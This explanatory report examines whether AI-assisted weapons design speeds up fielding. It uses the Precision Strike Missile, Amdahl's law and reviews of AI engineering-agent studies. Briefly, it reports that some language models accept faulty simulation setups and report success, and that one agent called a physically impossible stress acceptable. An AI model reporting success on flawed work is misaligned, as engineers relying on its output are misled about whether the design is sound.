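# Does faster AI-assisted weapons design lead to faster fielded military capability?

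## From a new design to a usable weapon

Weapons development turns a military need into equipment that trained people can use in combat. It starts from a stated requirement, such as a missile that must reach a certain distance, and runs through design, prototypes, testing, approval, purchase, manufacture and training. For a large weapon, this takes years. Artificial intelligence (AI) can shorten one part of the process, the design stage, which turns the requirement into drawings, models or code complete enough to build and test. For example, engineers use AI tools to search through possible shapes for a component or to write and check software.

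A new design is useful in war only once it becomes fielded capability, meaning a weapon that trained units have in useful numbers and know how to use and maintain. People disagree about how much sooner faster design would lead to fielded weapons because they disagree about what happens between the two stages. The United States probably has the fullest public record of those intermediate steps, because its law requires auditors and test officials to report to Congress on individual programs.

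### The requirement and the first prototypes

The Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), a ballistic missile built by Lockheed Martin, is a fairly ordinary example. The US Army fires it from its existing rocket launchers at targets between 70 and more than 400 kilometers away. The Army is developing it in four versions, called increments. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers the first two.

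Increment 4 of the Precision Strike Missile is still early in this process. The U.S. Army's *Portfolio Acquisition Executive for Fires Hosts Precision Strike Missile Increment 4* lists a range of 1,000 kilometers and compatibility with HIMARS, the Army's truck-mounted launcher, among the missile's priorities. The armed service states such a need, and a separate authority validates it. (The joint process for doing this changed in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university.) Even at this stage, work can be sent back. The head of the service may recommend ending a program that no longer matches an approved need, and a technology that looks likely to delay a major program has to mature outside it.

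Prototypes come next, often from several firms at once. In September 2026 the US Army signed agreements with five companies to build long-range missile prototypes (Sampson, 2026, *US Army selects five companies for PrSM development*). The Army plans competitive flight tests for Increment 4 of the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) in 2027 and 2028.

### Who decides, and when the clock starts

Formal reviews separate the stages. At each review, one official, the milestone decision authority, makes the final decision; boards and staff only advise. That official may be the Pentagon's acquisition chief or the acquisition head of the service concerned, depending mostly on the program's cost. The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) sets these rules. Some of the titles are changing. In July 2026, the U.S. Air Force renamed its executives "portfolio acquisition executives"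 and moved authority toward the people in charge of each mission area.

An early review, Milestone A, lets a program spend money on maturing its technology. Three later decisions matter more for the speed of fielding.

| Decision | What it allows | What the official looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone B | The formal start of the program and of full engineering development | A validated requirement, full funding in the multiyear budget plan, risks under control |
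| Milestone C | A small first production run, known as low-rate initial production | A stable production design, good developmental test results, no serious manufacturing risks |
| Full-rate production decision | Production in quantity | Operational test results, control of the manufacturing process, acceptable reliability, working maintenance and support |

The most common measure of speed is cycle time, which Dwyer (2020), in *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs*, defines as the time from a program's formal start to initial operational capability (IOC). The formal start is usually Milestone B, but for some programs, often upgrades of existing systems, it is Milestone C. IOC is the point at which some units have the system in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. A military authority declares IOC once the designated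 unit is equipped, trained and able to carry out missions. The rest of the force may wait much longer for the system.

*Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, gives September 2021 as the date of Milestone B for PrSM Increment 1 and March 2026 as the date by which the Army expected to reach initial operational capability. The planned cycle time, counted from Milestone B, is therefore about four and a half years. However, Defence Industry Europe's *Precision Strike Missile PrSM expanded U.S. Army long range fires* dates the first test firing to December 2019, 21 months before Milestone B.

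Engineers normally complete a weapon's preliminary design before Milestone B and its detailed design afterward. A critical design review then clears them to build pre-production prototypes or write the code. An AI tool that saved a year of preliminary design could therefore bring a weapon into service a year earlier without changing its official cycle time, so anyone looking only at cycle times could miss the effect of AI.

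### Testing and certification

Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its specification. The program office and the contractor run much of it together, and a failure sends the work back to the engineers. In February 2025, for example, a software fault caused a failed flight test of the US Navy's AARGM-ER, an air-launched missile for attacking enemy air defenses. The program traced the fault to a lack of rigor in the contractor's development and testing. The Navy then told the contractor that it would accept no missiles until tests had verified that they were safe to use and performed as expected. GAO reported that officials had once expected initial operational capability in July 2024, but by mid-2026 expected it in September 2026.

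Certification is formal approval that a system is safe or secure enough to fly, fire or connect to a network. The authority that grants it is usually outside the design team and requires evidence, some of which now concerns hacking. Testers looked for cyber weaknesses in the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) with the program's cooperation in September 2024, and acted as attackers in May 2025.

Operational testing checks whether ordinary soldiers can use the weapon to do the job in realistic conditions. According to the National Academies, the services have had test commands independent of the developers since 1971, and Congress added DOT&E in 1983. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, a major program may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing and DOT&E's director has reported the results to Congress. The contractor's employees may not help conduct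 the test unless they would also operate or support the weapon in combat. An assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation does not count as operational testing, which limits what AI can do here unless the law changes, however good the simulations become.

PrSM's operational test ended in September 2025. Soldiers fired four missiles at targets in a mock staging area 200 kilometers away (Ames 2025, *Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series*). The program had failures in the first phase of the test. Officials told GAO that they had since overcome them, but the full-rate production decision slipped by six months. DOT&E wanted the Army to fund more test missiles and to keep testing against countermeasures such as GPS jamming.

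Tests can take a long time even when nothing fails. The Navy is developing a more lethal version of its MK 54 lightweight torpedo, and GAO found that the program expects several years between completing the hardware design and holding an operational demonstration. Finding a suitable target, such as a submarine, could delay the demonstration further. The program office says this period is not a gap, because it plans to use the operational tests to finish the software and to start hardware production in the meantime.

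### Factories, training and doctrine

After a weapon is approved for full-rate production, the manufacturer still has to find parts, tools and workers, and Congress still has to provide the money. Lockheed Martin agreed with the Pentagon in March 2026 to quadruple PrSM production, but Lawrence (2026) notes in *Army inks $1.2B contract with Lockheed for Precision Strike Missile* that such agreements depend on later appropriations. A missing component or a smaller budget can delay a missile even when its design is settled.

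Programs develop simulators and other training devices alongside the weapon, and testers evaluate the training as well as the hardware. Doctrine is a force's agreed teaching on how to fight, including which targets justify an expensive missile and how to use it alongside aircraft and other artillery. Units also need detailed tactics, techniques and procedures. Test results help the Army write these, which was one of DOT&E's reasons for asking for more test missiles. PrSM is probably an easy case, since it fits launchers that crews already know. A weapon with no predecessor may need new units and new career paths before anyone can use it well.

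Other states divide these steps and the authority over them differently, and smaller states often avoid much of the design stage by buying into another country's program. *UK to procure PrSM for long-range strike capability* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom decided in July 2026 to join PrSM. Australia is already a paying partner. Both countries still have to take delivery and train their own units.

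### Three things "faster" can mean

Sometimes "faster" means that the first unit gets the weapon earlier, which is roughly what cycle time measures. The Army added an early-fielding route to PrSM in 2021 and began fielding missiles in September 2023, two years before operational testing ended. The law allows the Pentagon to put a weapon into use before the full-rate production decision, provided the test director reports to Congress as soon as practicable.

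Faster fielding can also mean having more weapons by a given date. The Army first fired PrSM in combat in the early days of the 2026 war with Iran. By that July, program officials counted nearly 100 missiles delivered in total. Lawrence recounts that in early August, Reuters cited anonymous sources who said US forces had used "virtually all" of them. The Army had a working weapon and trained crews, but few missiles left. Dwyer states that cycle time does not measure how quickly a program produces weapons in its later phases.

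The two meanings are connected through production rate, because a state that can build quickly gains more weapons from time saved in design. Suppose faster design lets production start six months earlier. At 98 missiles a year, the number the Army had funds for in fiscal 2024, the head start adds 49 missiles. At the 400 a year that Lockheed Martin was aiming for in 2025, it adds 200. These figures are for a factory that runs at its full rate from the first day, which real ones don't.

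The last meaning is changing weapons already in use more quickly. PrSM Increment 2 adds a seeker that can find moving ships. Increment 2 first flew in February 2026, and the Army signed a production contract worth more than $1.2 billion seven months later, in September. That was quick, but the Army expects production under the contract to run until 2031. A software update to a missile already in storage needs no new production line, so faster design may matter most for such updates.

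### Two views of what sets the pace

One view is that the later stages determine how long a program takes, so faster design changes little. Test ranges, target ships, soldiers' time, production lines and budgets are all scarce, and finishing a design sooner doesn't change that. If a program spends one year on design and six on everything else, instant design would save only one year of the seven. Having more candidate designs might also lengthen the queue for the test range. Dwyer's study of US programs lends this view some support. She concludes that major programs "may have a speed limit", and that the Pentagon may have to change its requirements or build simpler systems to field them faster.

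In *Acquisition Cycle Time*, Tate (2016) argues that this limit comes largely from complexity. He cites work on space probes in which development time rose with complexity, and in which nearly all the partial or complete failures were probes that NASA had tried to develop faster than their complexity allowed. He adds that software schedules can be shortened only slightly before rushed work starts to create rework. This evidence supports the idea of a speed limit but doesn't show that the limit lies in the later stages. If it lies in writing software, it is in the part of development where AI tools might help most. Tate's employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, reaches nearly that conclusion in a summary of his argument, which says that where software limits the schedule, the way to field complex systems sooner is to require less software or to make major breakthroughs in software productivity.

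The opposing view is that faster and better design removes later work. Tate asks whether testing causes delay or is "merely the bearer of bad news", and those who believe the latter look to better design for the remedy. Engineers who can try many more variants on a computer should find more faults before flight testing, and can choose shapes and parts that are easier to manufacture. GAO has long urged the Pentagon to take a similar approach, with or without AI, using short cycles of design and user testing supported by digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system kept up to date with real data. Its evidence comes mainly from leading commercial companies, and few US weapon programs have built a twin that meets its standard, so the benefit for weapons is still largely an expectation, though a reasonable one. Holders of this view add that AI can also help to plan tests, analyze their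 results, run factories and draft contracts, which would shorten the later stages too.

Both sides can accept that a bad design wastes time later, but they differ over how much of the later time goes to fixing the design and how much goes to work that even a perfect design would need. AARGM-ER's failed flight looks like a design problem that better software work might have prevented. Even with a flawless design, PrSM would still have needed test firings by soldiers, a factory to build it, and funding from Congress for more than the first hundred missiles.

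## How much a faster design stage can shorten the whole process

If AI speeds up design but not the later stages, the time those stages take limits how much sooner a weapon can arrive. This reasoning comes from a 1960s argument about computers. Some engineers wanted to build faster machines by linking many processors to share a job. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, replied that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were data housekeeping, which apparently had to run one step after another. Extra processors would not speed up that part. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was "wasted" unless sequential processing became faster by nearly as much.

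### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's paper has no equations, but others turned his point into a formula, now known as Amdahl's law. To apply it to a weapon program, let p be the share of the total time that goes to design. Let s be the design uplift, meaning how many times faster design becomes with AI. Then:

new total time = old total time × [(1 − p) + p/s]

The term 1 − p stands for everything other than design. AI doesn't change it here, so it sets a floor under the total.

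A hypothetical 12-year program that spends a quarter of its time on design (p = 0.25) has three years of design and nine years of everything else. If design becomes ten times faster (s = 10), the three years shrink to 0.3 and the program takes 9.3 years. The design uplift is 10, but the fielding uplift, which is how many times faster the military gets its weapon, is only about 1.3. Making design a hundred times faster would save only about three more months, and no design speedup could bring the program below nine years.

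If design runs ten times as fast and every other stage runs twice as fast, the program takes 4.8 years. Doubling the speed of the other stages alone would give 7.5 years, almost two years less than speeding up design tenfold alone.

The result depends heavily on p, as the same 12-year program shows with different design shares:

| Design's share of the 12 years | Total if design is twice as fast | Total if design is ten times as fast | Total if design is instant |
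|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4 years | 10.9 years | 10.8 years |
| 25% | 10.5 years | 9.3 years | 9.0 years |
| 50% | 9.0 years | 6.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 75% | 7.5 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

People who disagree about AI and weapons may therefore be using different values of p without noticing. The value is low if they count only the work before the first prototype, and much higher if they also count the code written during engineering development and the redesign that follows a failed test. An official schedule might list some of that additional work under testing.

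### When stages overlap

The formula holds only if the stages follow one another. In real programs, a lot of work happens at the same time, and the finishing date depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of tasks where each must finish before the next can start. Speeding up a task that isn't on the critical path doesn't make the program finish sooner.

Suppose a missile's hardware takes five years to develop, its software takes six years starting at the same time, and testing the two together then takes two years. The program takes eight years. If AI made the software work ten times faster, it would be finished in about seven months, but the program would still take seven years because testing would have to wait for the hardware. Applying Amdahl's law with software as three-quarters of the schedule would wrongly predict 2.6 years.

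Tate says the critical path in weapon programs has historically run mostly through hardware, but he thinks software may be taking over. He used COCOMO II, a tool for estimating software effort, to calculate how long large and fairly difficult software projects should take, and compared the results with the cycle times of recent software-heavy programs. The estimates looked like a lower limit on those cycle times. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because Tate calls his curve of estimates notional and it can't show what delayed any particular program. Even if he is right, faster coding would help such programs only until hardware became the critical path again.

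### When stages repeat

Amdahl's law overestimates the time saved by faster design when design overlaps with other stages. If design and testing are repeated, it can also underestimate the saving, because a better design may need fewer rounds of testing.

Suppose a missile goes through four rounds of redesign and testing, each with three months of redesign and nine months of testing. That takes 48 months. Redesigning ten times faster cuts the total to 37.2 months, as Amdahl's law predicts when design takes a quarter of the time. Now suppose the engineers redesign at their old pace but use better tools to catch faults before each test, so they need only two rounds. That takes 24 months, which saves more than twice as much time as the faster redesign. With both improvements, the total is 18.6 months.

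If hurried redesign adds a fifth round, the program takes 46.5 months even at the faster pace, and nearly all of the time saved is lost. A sixth round brings the total to almost 56 months, longer than the program took without AI. How often a design tool's designs pass a physical test therefore matters at least as much as how quickly it produces them.

### Limits on hurrying a project

Fred Brooks's classic 1975 book on software, *The Mythical Man-Month*, gives reasons to doubt that a program can keep speeding up by spending more. Brooks observed that adding staff to a late software project makes it take longer. According to Tate, he also argued that a project's duration depends strongly on how much coordination its parts require, and that every system has a minimum number of defects, which rises with complexity. He also held that programmers both complete known tasks and discover new ones,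 and that there is a limit to how efficiently they can do either.

Lawrence Putnam built a mathematical model on similar reasoning in 1978. For a given set of requirements, a project has a natural schedule at which it costs least. A slower project costs more because its staff are underused, and a faster one costs more because people complete work before they know what it needs to be and then have to redo it. There is also a sharp limit, and projects that try to go much faster than the natural schedule generally fail.

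AI probably weakens some of these limits more than others. Coordination is a promising case, because if AI lets ten people do the work of twenty, the number of pairs who might need to agree on something falls from 190 to 45. Discovering problems is harder to speed up, because engineers may learn that a seeker overheats, or that tired soldiers misread a display, only when somebody builds the system and uses it. Faster coding makes that happen sooner only if the code was causing the delay.

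### Earlier weapons and more weapons

Amdahl's law is about when a process ends. The number of weapons a force has by a given date needs a separate formula. If a factory makes r units a year from time t0 onward, then by a later time t it has made:

N = r(t − t0)

Suppose a factory makes 500 missiles a year from year 6 of a program, so the force has 2,000 by year 10. If faster design lets production start a year earlier, the force has 2,500 by then. If design takes as long as before but the factory makes 1,000 missiles a year, the force has 4,000.

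Which improvement is better depends on how many missiles the force needs. With the head start, the first 200 arrive after 5.4 years, compared with 6.2 years with the faster factory. But reaching 2,000 takes 9 years with the head start and 8 with the faster factory. Both take the same time to reach 1,000. So an AI tool's fielding uplift can be respectable for a small elite unit but poor for a whole army.

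Design can affect the production rate r as well as the start time t0, since a factory can build an easier design faster. Counting only the earlier start would leave out this benefit.

### If the other stages change too

The weakest assumption in most of these calculations is that the rest of the process stays fixed. People respond to a bottleneck once they see it. In the 12-year example, design takes up only 3 percent of the remaining time after it becomes ten times faster. Cutting the other stages by a tenth would then save almost 11 months, so a sensible manager would turn to those next. Amdahl expected something similar in computing, and noted that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another. He also warned that removing past bottlenecks had been hard: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks."

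Relieving one bottleneck can also make the next one worse. Suppose a test range can test four designs a year and receives three. If AI raises the number of designs to 30 a year, the range can still test only four, and the other 26 join the queue each year. Someone then has to choose which designs to test, and the quality of that choice starts to matter more than the speed of design.

A program can move money and staff to wherever the delay is. If it needs fewer design engineers, it could spend the savings on test missiles or a second shift at the factory. This would help most where the later stage is short of money. It would help less where the later stage is short of experienced people, because design engineers can't readily do the work of rocket-motor technicians, and Brooks's warning about adding people to late software projects may apply to test teams too.

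When each design takes less work, engineers can also try several at once. Suppose each design has a 30 percent chance of passing a 12-month round of design and testing. Engineers who try one at a time will need 3.3 rounds on average, or 40 months. If they try four at once, the chance that at least one passes in a given round is 76 percent, and the average wait falls to about 16 months. Trying four at once takes four times the testing capacity in each round. The 16-month figure also assumes that the designs fail for unrelated reasons. Four variants from the same AI model could share one wrong assumption about airflow around a fin, and then all four would probably fail.

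*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) disputes the law's assumption that the job stays the same size. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, where Gustafson worked, ran three physics and engineering programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was sequential, so Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times. The researchers got more than 1,000 times because they let the problem grow with the machine. Gustafson pointed out that people with more computing power normally run a finer or longer simulation instead of getting the same answer sooner.

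This means a military can get more from AI, but not necessarily sooner. Gustafson's users kept the running time constant and used their gain to get a bigger result. A military that did the same would still spend 12 years but end up with a more elaborate weapon. Tate suggests that something like this has already happened. He found no general rise in the cycle times of major US programs, even though the weapons became far more complex. He offers one plausible explanation, which is that design and manufacturing methods improved at about the same rate.

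A military could instead use faster design to develop simpler weapons and replace them more often. Tate thinks the things a military can get quickly include commercial products, upgrades that use mature technology, combinations of existing systems such as HIMARS, which put a proven rocket launcher on a standard truck, and new systems with very limited requirements. He warns that the advantage of these limited new systems may not last long and that they will need more rounded successors. Faster design would make those successors less of a burden. But each one would still need its own tests and certification, and crews would have to learn it, so a force that buys five simple weapons instead of one complicated weapon may go through the later stages five times.

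### The wider dispute about bottlenecks

Researchers are having a similar argument about AI and the whole economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be slow. They distinguish three stages (inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through society) and see speed limits at each one. AlphaZero, an AI system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of trial and correction but took more than two decades, because developers could safely expand driving on real roads only so far in each round.

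Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, and they cite the electrification of factories as an example. Almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, the gains still hardly showed in productivity figures. Owners had to rearrange whole factories around production lines, and change how they hired and trained workers, before electric power made much difference. They don't discuss the risks of military AI in the essay, so applying the argument to weapons extends it, but testing a weapon on a range has a lot in common with testing a vehicle on a public road.

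A later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own technical design. Their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), gives more attention to removing those limits. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, but they complain that people often stop at finding a bottleneck, which should be the "starting point" of the analysis. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether trials could become faster too, for instance through testing by computer simulation. For US weapons, that would mean changing the legal rule against relying on simulation alone in operational testing.

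*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked mainly at cautious ones such as hospitals. It names the military as one of the three adopters that matter most. It also argues that learning from the real world need not be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently from each attempt would not need decades on the road.

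For weapons, this argument is about the number of test rounds, and it has some force. If an AI system could learn as much from one failed flight as engineers now learn from three, the program in the 48-month example would finish much sooner. But a program also tests a weapon to convince people outside the design team that it is safe and works, and those people may want the same number of flights however quickly the designers learn. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI will meet more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, though it doesn't expect them to be insurmountable.

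In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that "truly convincing simulations" would count against his view, as would AI that can transfer what it learns in games to open-ended tasks. For a weapon, the corresponding evidence would be a simulation that predicts flight-test results well enough for testers to run fewer flight tests.

Other authors expect AI to speed up production as well as research. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the organization Forethought, describes how this might happen. At first, AI would direct human workers, watching them through cameras and microphones, advising them in real time and reorganizing whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run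 organizations and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. Robots would then build more robots and factories, and the number of robots might at first take about a year to double.

The tenfold figure deserves a lot of caution because it rests largely on gaps between average and top performers. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, but that doesn't show that advice from an AI would close the gap. Some of the gap must come from better equipment, which Davidson and Hadshar agree AI would improve more slowly. A yearly doubling has some independent support. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate about the same rate for a fully automated economy. But both estimates assume that machines can already do physical work without people.

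Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the rapid improvement of AI, and to go more slowly, because physical work is harder to automate and factories take time to build. If they are right about the order, AI will for a time design weapons very quickly while people and existing machines still build them. Amdahl's law would apply fairly well during that period, even though Davidson and Hadshar disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about what comes afterward.

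If production started to double every year, finishing a design early would matter more. Suppose the factory makes 500 missiles in its first year, then 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. By year 10 the force has 7,500 missiles. If production starts a year earlier, it has 15,500, so the year saved in design accounts for more than half of the stockpile, compared with a fifth in the example with a constant rate. Davidson and Hadshar concede that some kinds of equipment might improve more slowly than others and hold back the rest. If rocket motors were among the slower kinds, missile output could grow only as fast as the supply of motors.

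## What tests of AI design tools have measured

Applying Amdahl's law requires an estimate of how much AI speeds up design. A direct way to measure this would be to give two groups of engineers the same task, one with an AI tool and one without, and time how long each takes to produce equally good designs. Published tests of AI in aerospace and mechanical design rarely do this. Most compare how long the tool took with a rough estimate of how long the work usually takes.

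Most of the tools are agents, in which a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) repeatedly runs other software, reads the results and chooses the next step. Conventional simulation programs, rather than the language model, usually calculate airflow and stress.

### Half an hour for a compressor, three hours for a wing

*TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences for designing turbomachinery, such as the compressors in jet engines. A user types in the airflow, pressure and efficiency the compressor needs. One AI model proposes blade shapes, another quickly predicts their performance, and slower simulations then check airflow and stress. The team says the whole workflow takes about 30 minutes on 30 processor cores, compared with "several weeks" for conventional design.

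The system needs half an hour to simulate a single operating condition. In the team's worked example, it simulated ten designs and then ran four of them across a range of conditions, which would take much longer unless it had many more cores. Nobody timed an engineer on the same task, so the "several weeks" is an assertion. Cutting three working weeks, or about 120 hours, to half an hour would make the work 240 times faster, but Du and colleagues call it an order-of-magnitude reduction, which would be about ten times.

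The half hour also excludes the time spent building a database of variations on one compressor blade and using it to train the model that proposes shapes. A very different blade would probably require repeating part of that work. Du and colleagues list dependence on training data among the problems still to solve.

In the airflow simulations, 124 of 130 shapes produced valid results, and their performance came close to what the user had asked for. The stress results were poor. The system recommended a design with a simulated peak stress of 10.6 gigapascals and described it as within the limits of advanced compressor alloys. That stress is about 17 times the yield strength of a common aerospace titanium alloy at 400 °C, which *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) gives as 0.62 gigapascals. The fault may lie in the simulation's setup rather than in the blade, but the system should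 have flagged it either way. The half hour doesn't include the time an engineer would need to find and fix the problem.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), at the universities of Stuttgart and Exeter, asked a group of AI agents in *Engineering.ai* to design a light, quiet and efficient wing for a small drone. The agents chose four standard wing cross-sections, simulated them in 12 combinations of speed and angle, picked the best and then tried 432 versions of the internal structure. The job took two to three hours. All 432 structural simulations ran without a failure or any human help, which is impressive automation but little evidence of how good the wing is.

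Xu and colleagues say in one place that setup time falls "from weeks to hours" and in another that it falls from days to minutes, but again they did not time anyone. The fairest comparison would be with an engineer who writes an ordinary script, since a script can also work through hundreds of variants overnight.

The gain in quality is uncertain too. The final design had a predicted stress of 224 megapascals, 18 percent below the 274 of the best of the 432, but the prediction had an uncertainty of 51, about as large as the improvement. The noise model rated all four cross-sections exactly equally loud at each speed, so noise played no part in the choice even though the user had asked for a quiet wing. Xu and colleagues treat this as a discovery about wings, but the model could also have been too crude to tell the cross-sections apart. When the team checked it against NASA measurements, its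 typical error was 4 to 6 decibels, more than the whole difference in noise between the slowest and fastest speeds in the wing study.

For a weapon program like the 12-year example, it may not matter much whether such tools are 10 or 240 times faster. The share of the design stage that these tasks take up matters more, and neither test shows how large it is. If the aerodynamic design of a compressor takes three weeks and engineers go through it ten times, a tool could save up to 30 weeks, provided the rest of the engine was waiting for the compressor.

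### A better part for the same number of simulations

The best-controlled comparison concerns a medical device. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to redesign a magnesium stent, the small mesh tube that holds an artery open. The aim was to reduce strain in the metal without using more of it, a typical problem in mechanical engineering. The AI could change about 1,650 values in the computer model of the part and run up to 15 simulations, including one of the original design.

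The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Tosca, an industrial program that adjusts a part's shape automatically, the same starting design and the same budget. GPT-6 Astra reduced the measure of strain by 32 percent, while Tosca reduced it by about a tenth and then stopped improving. But Tosca refined the design well when it started from one that GPT-6 Astra had already reworked, so the two may be more useful together.

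Starostina and colleagues also checked whether the AI was using the simulation results. When they shuffled the strain figures among the bends of the stent, the AI no longer aimed its changes at the bends that were actually under the most strain, so it had evidently been using the results as well as general knowledge. Its advantage was smaller on an easier problem, a single bend with only four values to adjust, where a good conventional optimizer was competitive.

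Then, before anyone had made a stent, the team tested one of the AI's earlier designs in a more detailed simulation that the AI had never used. The design had 25 percent less strain than the original in the simpler model, but only 14 percent less in the detailed one. Other results held up better, and the most damaged spot had 63 percent less damage.

The AI calls cost $19. The 15 simulations took about two hours each, or some 30 hours in all, and mostly ran one after another because the researchers shared their software licenses with colleagues. Du and colleagues also found that simulation took up most of the computing time. Simulation is therefore a bottleneck within the design stage. More processors and licenses could relieve it, but a faster language model would hardly help.

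A person still had to write the simulation setup, because weaker language models accept wrong setups and report success. Someone also has to define which features of the part the AI may change. Starostina and colleagues don't report how long either job takes, so a design uplift can't be calculated from their experiment. The experiment does support the argument that AI can find better designs with the same simulation effort. Better designs might save a round of physical testing, which can be worth more than faster redesign.

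### A routine job at an engine manufacturer

Engineers in industry spend a lot of time on routine work, such as moving data between programs that don't work together. Pradas-Gómez and two colleagues tested an AI agent on one such task at GKN Aerospace in Sweden, which makes jet engine components and employs one of the three researchers. When a neighboring part of an engine changes, the engine manufacturer sends GKN new figures for the forces on GKN's component. GKN's engineers then convert these figures for use in a structural analysis.

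The new data came in a different file format from the previous delivery, used imperial units instead of metric, and had new names for some attachment points. A separate instruction required engineers to multiply certain forces by 1.04. An ordinary script would have stopped at the new format, and the new names would have made a later simulation fail. The units and the 1.04 correction were more dangerous, because a script that overlooked them could have produced wrong numbers without any warning.

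The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found all four differences. One engineer handed over the whole task and checked the output at the end, while another asked for one step at a time. Both got the same correct result. The agent then repeated the task ten times from scratch and passed every time.

The agent passed ten times out of ten. By the formula that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use, that result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the agent succeeds at least 74 percent of the time on this task. Showing a success rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence would take 299 passes in a row. The researchers' method keeps an engineer responsible for checking the output and leaves the calculations to software that the company has already verified.

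The researchers didn't measure the time saved, and they propose a controlled study of completion time as future work. Any time saved on the task would have to be weighed against preparation time, because the company's written procedures left out steps that experienced engineers knew by heart, and the team had to add them before the agent could follow the procedures reliably. On the other hand, an unnoticed units error might surface only in a later test, so catching it early could be worth far more than the hours saved on converting files.

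Pradas-Gómez and colleagues see two obstacles to delivering products earlier with such help. They expect people to contest the use of agents in certification work because nobody can formally verify an agent's reasoning. They also repeat a warning about a rebound effect. When earlier tools shortened development, companies made more complex products, which took about as long as before. Tate suspected a similar effect in US weapons development.

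### Chinese weapons and the bearing

In May 2026, the *South China Morning Post* reported that scientists said AI was "massively increasing" the speed of Chinese weapons development. Its main example was ChatBearing, an agent from Chongqing University that designs rolling bearings, which let shafts turn with little friction. The researchers published their work in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese defense engineering journal. According to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed*, a university digest of the newspaper's report, ChatBearing cut design time from several hours to under three minutes and reduced the total weight of the bearings. The agent calculates loads, selects a bearing using a database of thousands, and predicts how long it will last. The researchers tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on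 electric vehicle drivetrains.

If the figures are right, the design speedup for this task is large, perhaps a hundredfold, but the number of hours saved is modest. At four hours per bearing, a gearbox with 20 bearings would take one engineer 80 hours and ChatBearing one hour, a saving of about two working weeks each time the loads change. However, several hours per bearing can cover only the desk work. The digest also mentions that bearing design has traditionally relied on expensive testing under extreme conditions, and faster calculation doesn't shorten the time a bearing takes to wear out on a test rig. A helicopter also needs an engine, rotor blades, electronics and flight tests, so gearbox design may not be what delays it. A study of bearings can't establish the broader claim about weapons in general.

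UDLAP Observatorio Global says that language models largely cannot be used in China's classified weapons work, which runs on networks physically separate from the internet. Many experiments therefore remain exploratory and use nonsensitive material.

Chinese military researchers have found at least one way around this barrier. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes a 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Many of the researchers used distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a military intelligence and cyber warfare unit in Beijing had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used them to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks.

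The papers are good evidence of use. A researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analyzed more than 60 of them, and Reuters verified those and found about two dozen more cases. But none of the examples in The Citizen includes a measurement of how much sooner anyone finished a system, and several have little to do with speeding up design. Researchers at North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that classifies social media posts. Others shrank image-recognition models to run on drones, which may make a better drone but doesn't show that anyone designed it faster.

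### How far the designs got

Three more projects apply AI to longer parts of the design process. In *RocketAgent*, He, Mao and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the preliminary design of a small rocket thrust chamber. When its first search found no workable cooling design, an engineer authorized a change to an earlier decision, and the agent redid the work that depended on it. The controlled tests checked whether the system caught outdated data after such changes, but didn't time it against engineers. In *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) took three mechanical parts, including a gas-turbine blade, from a written description to an optimized design in simulation. The team, some of whom work at the China Ship Development and Design Center, reports less manual work in setting up the software. *LLM-Driven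 Framework for Industrial Design Automation* (2026) covers the steps from a first concept to a digital prototype.

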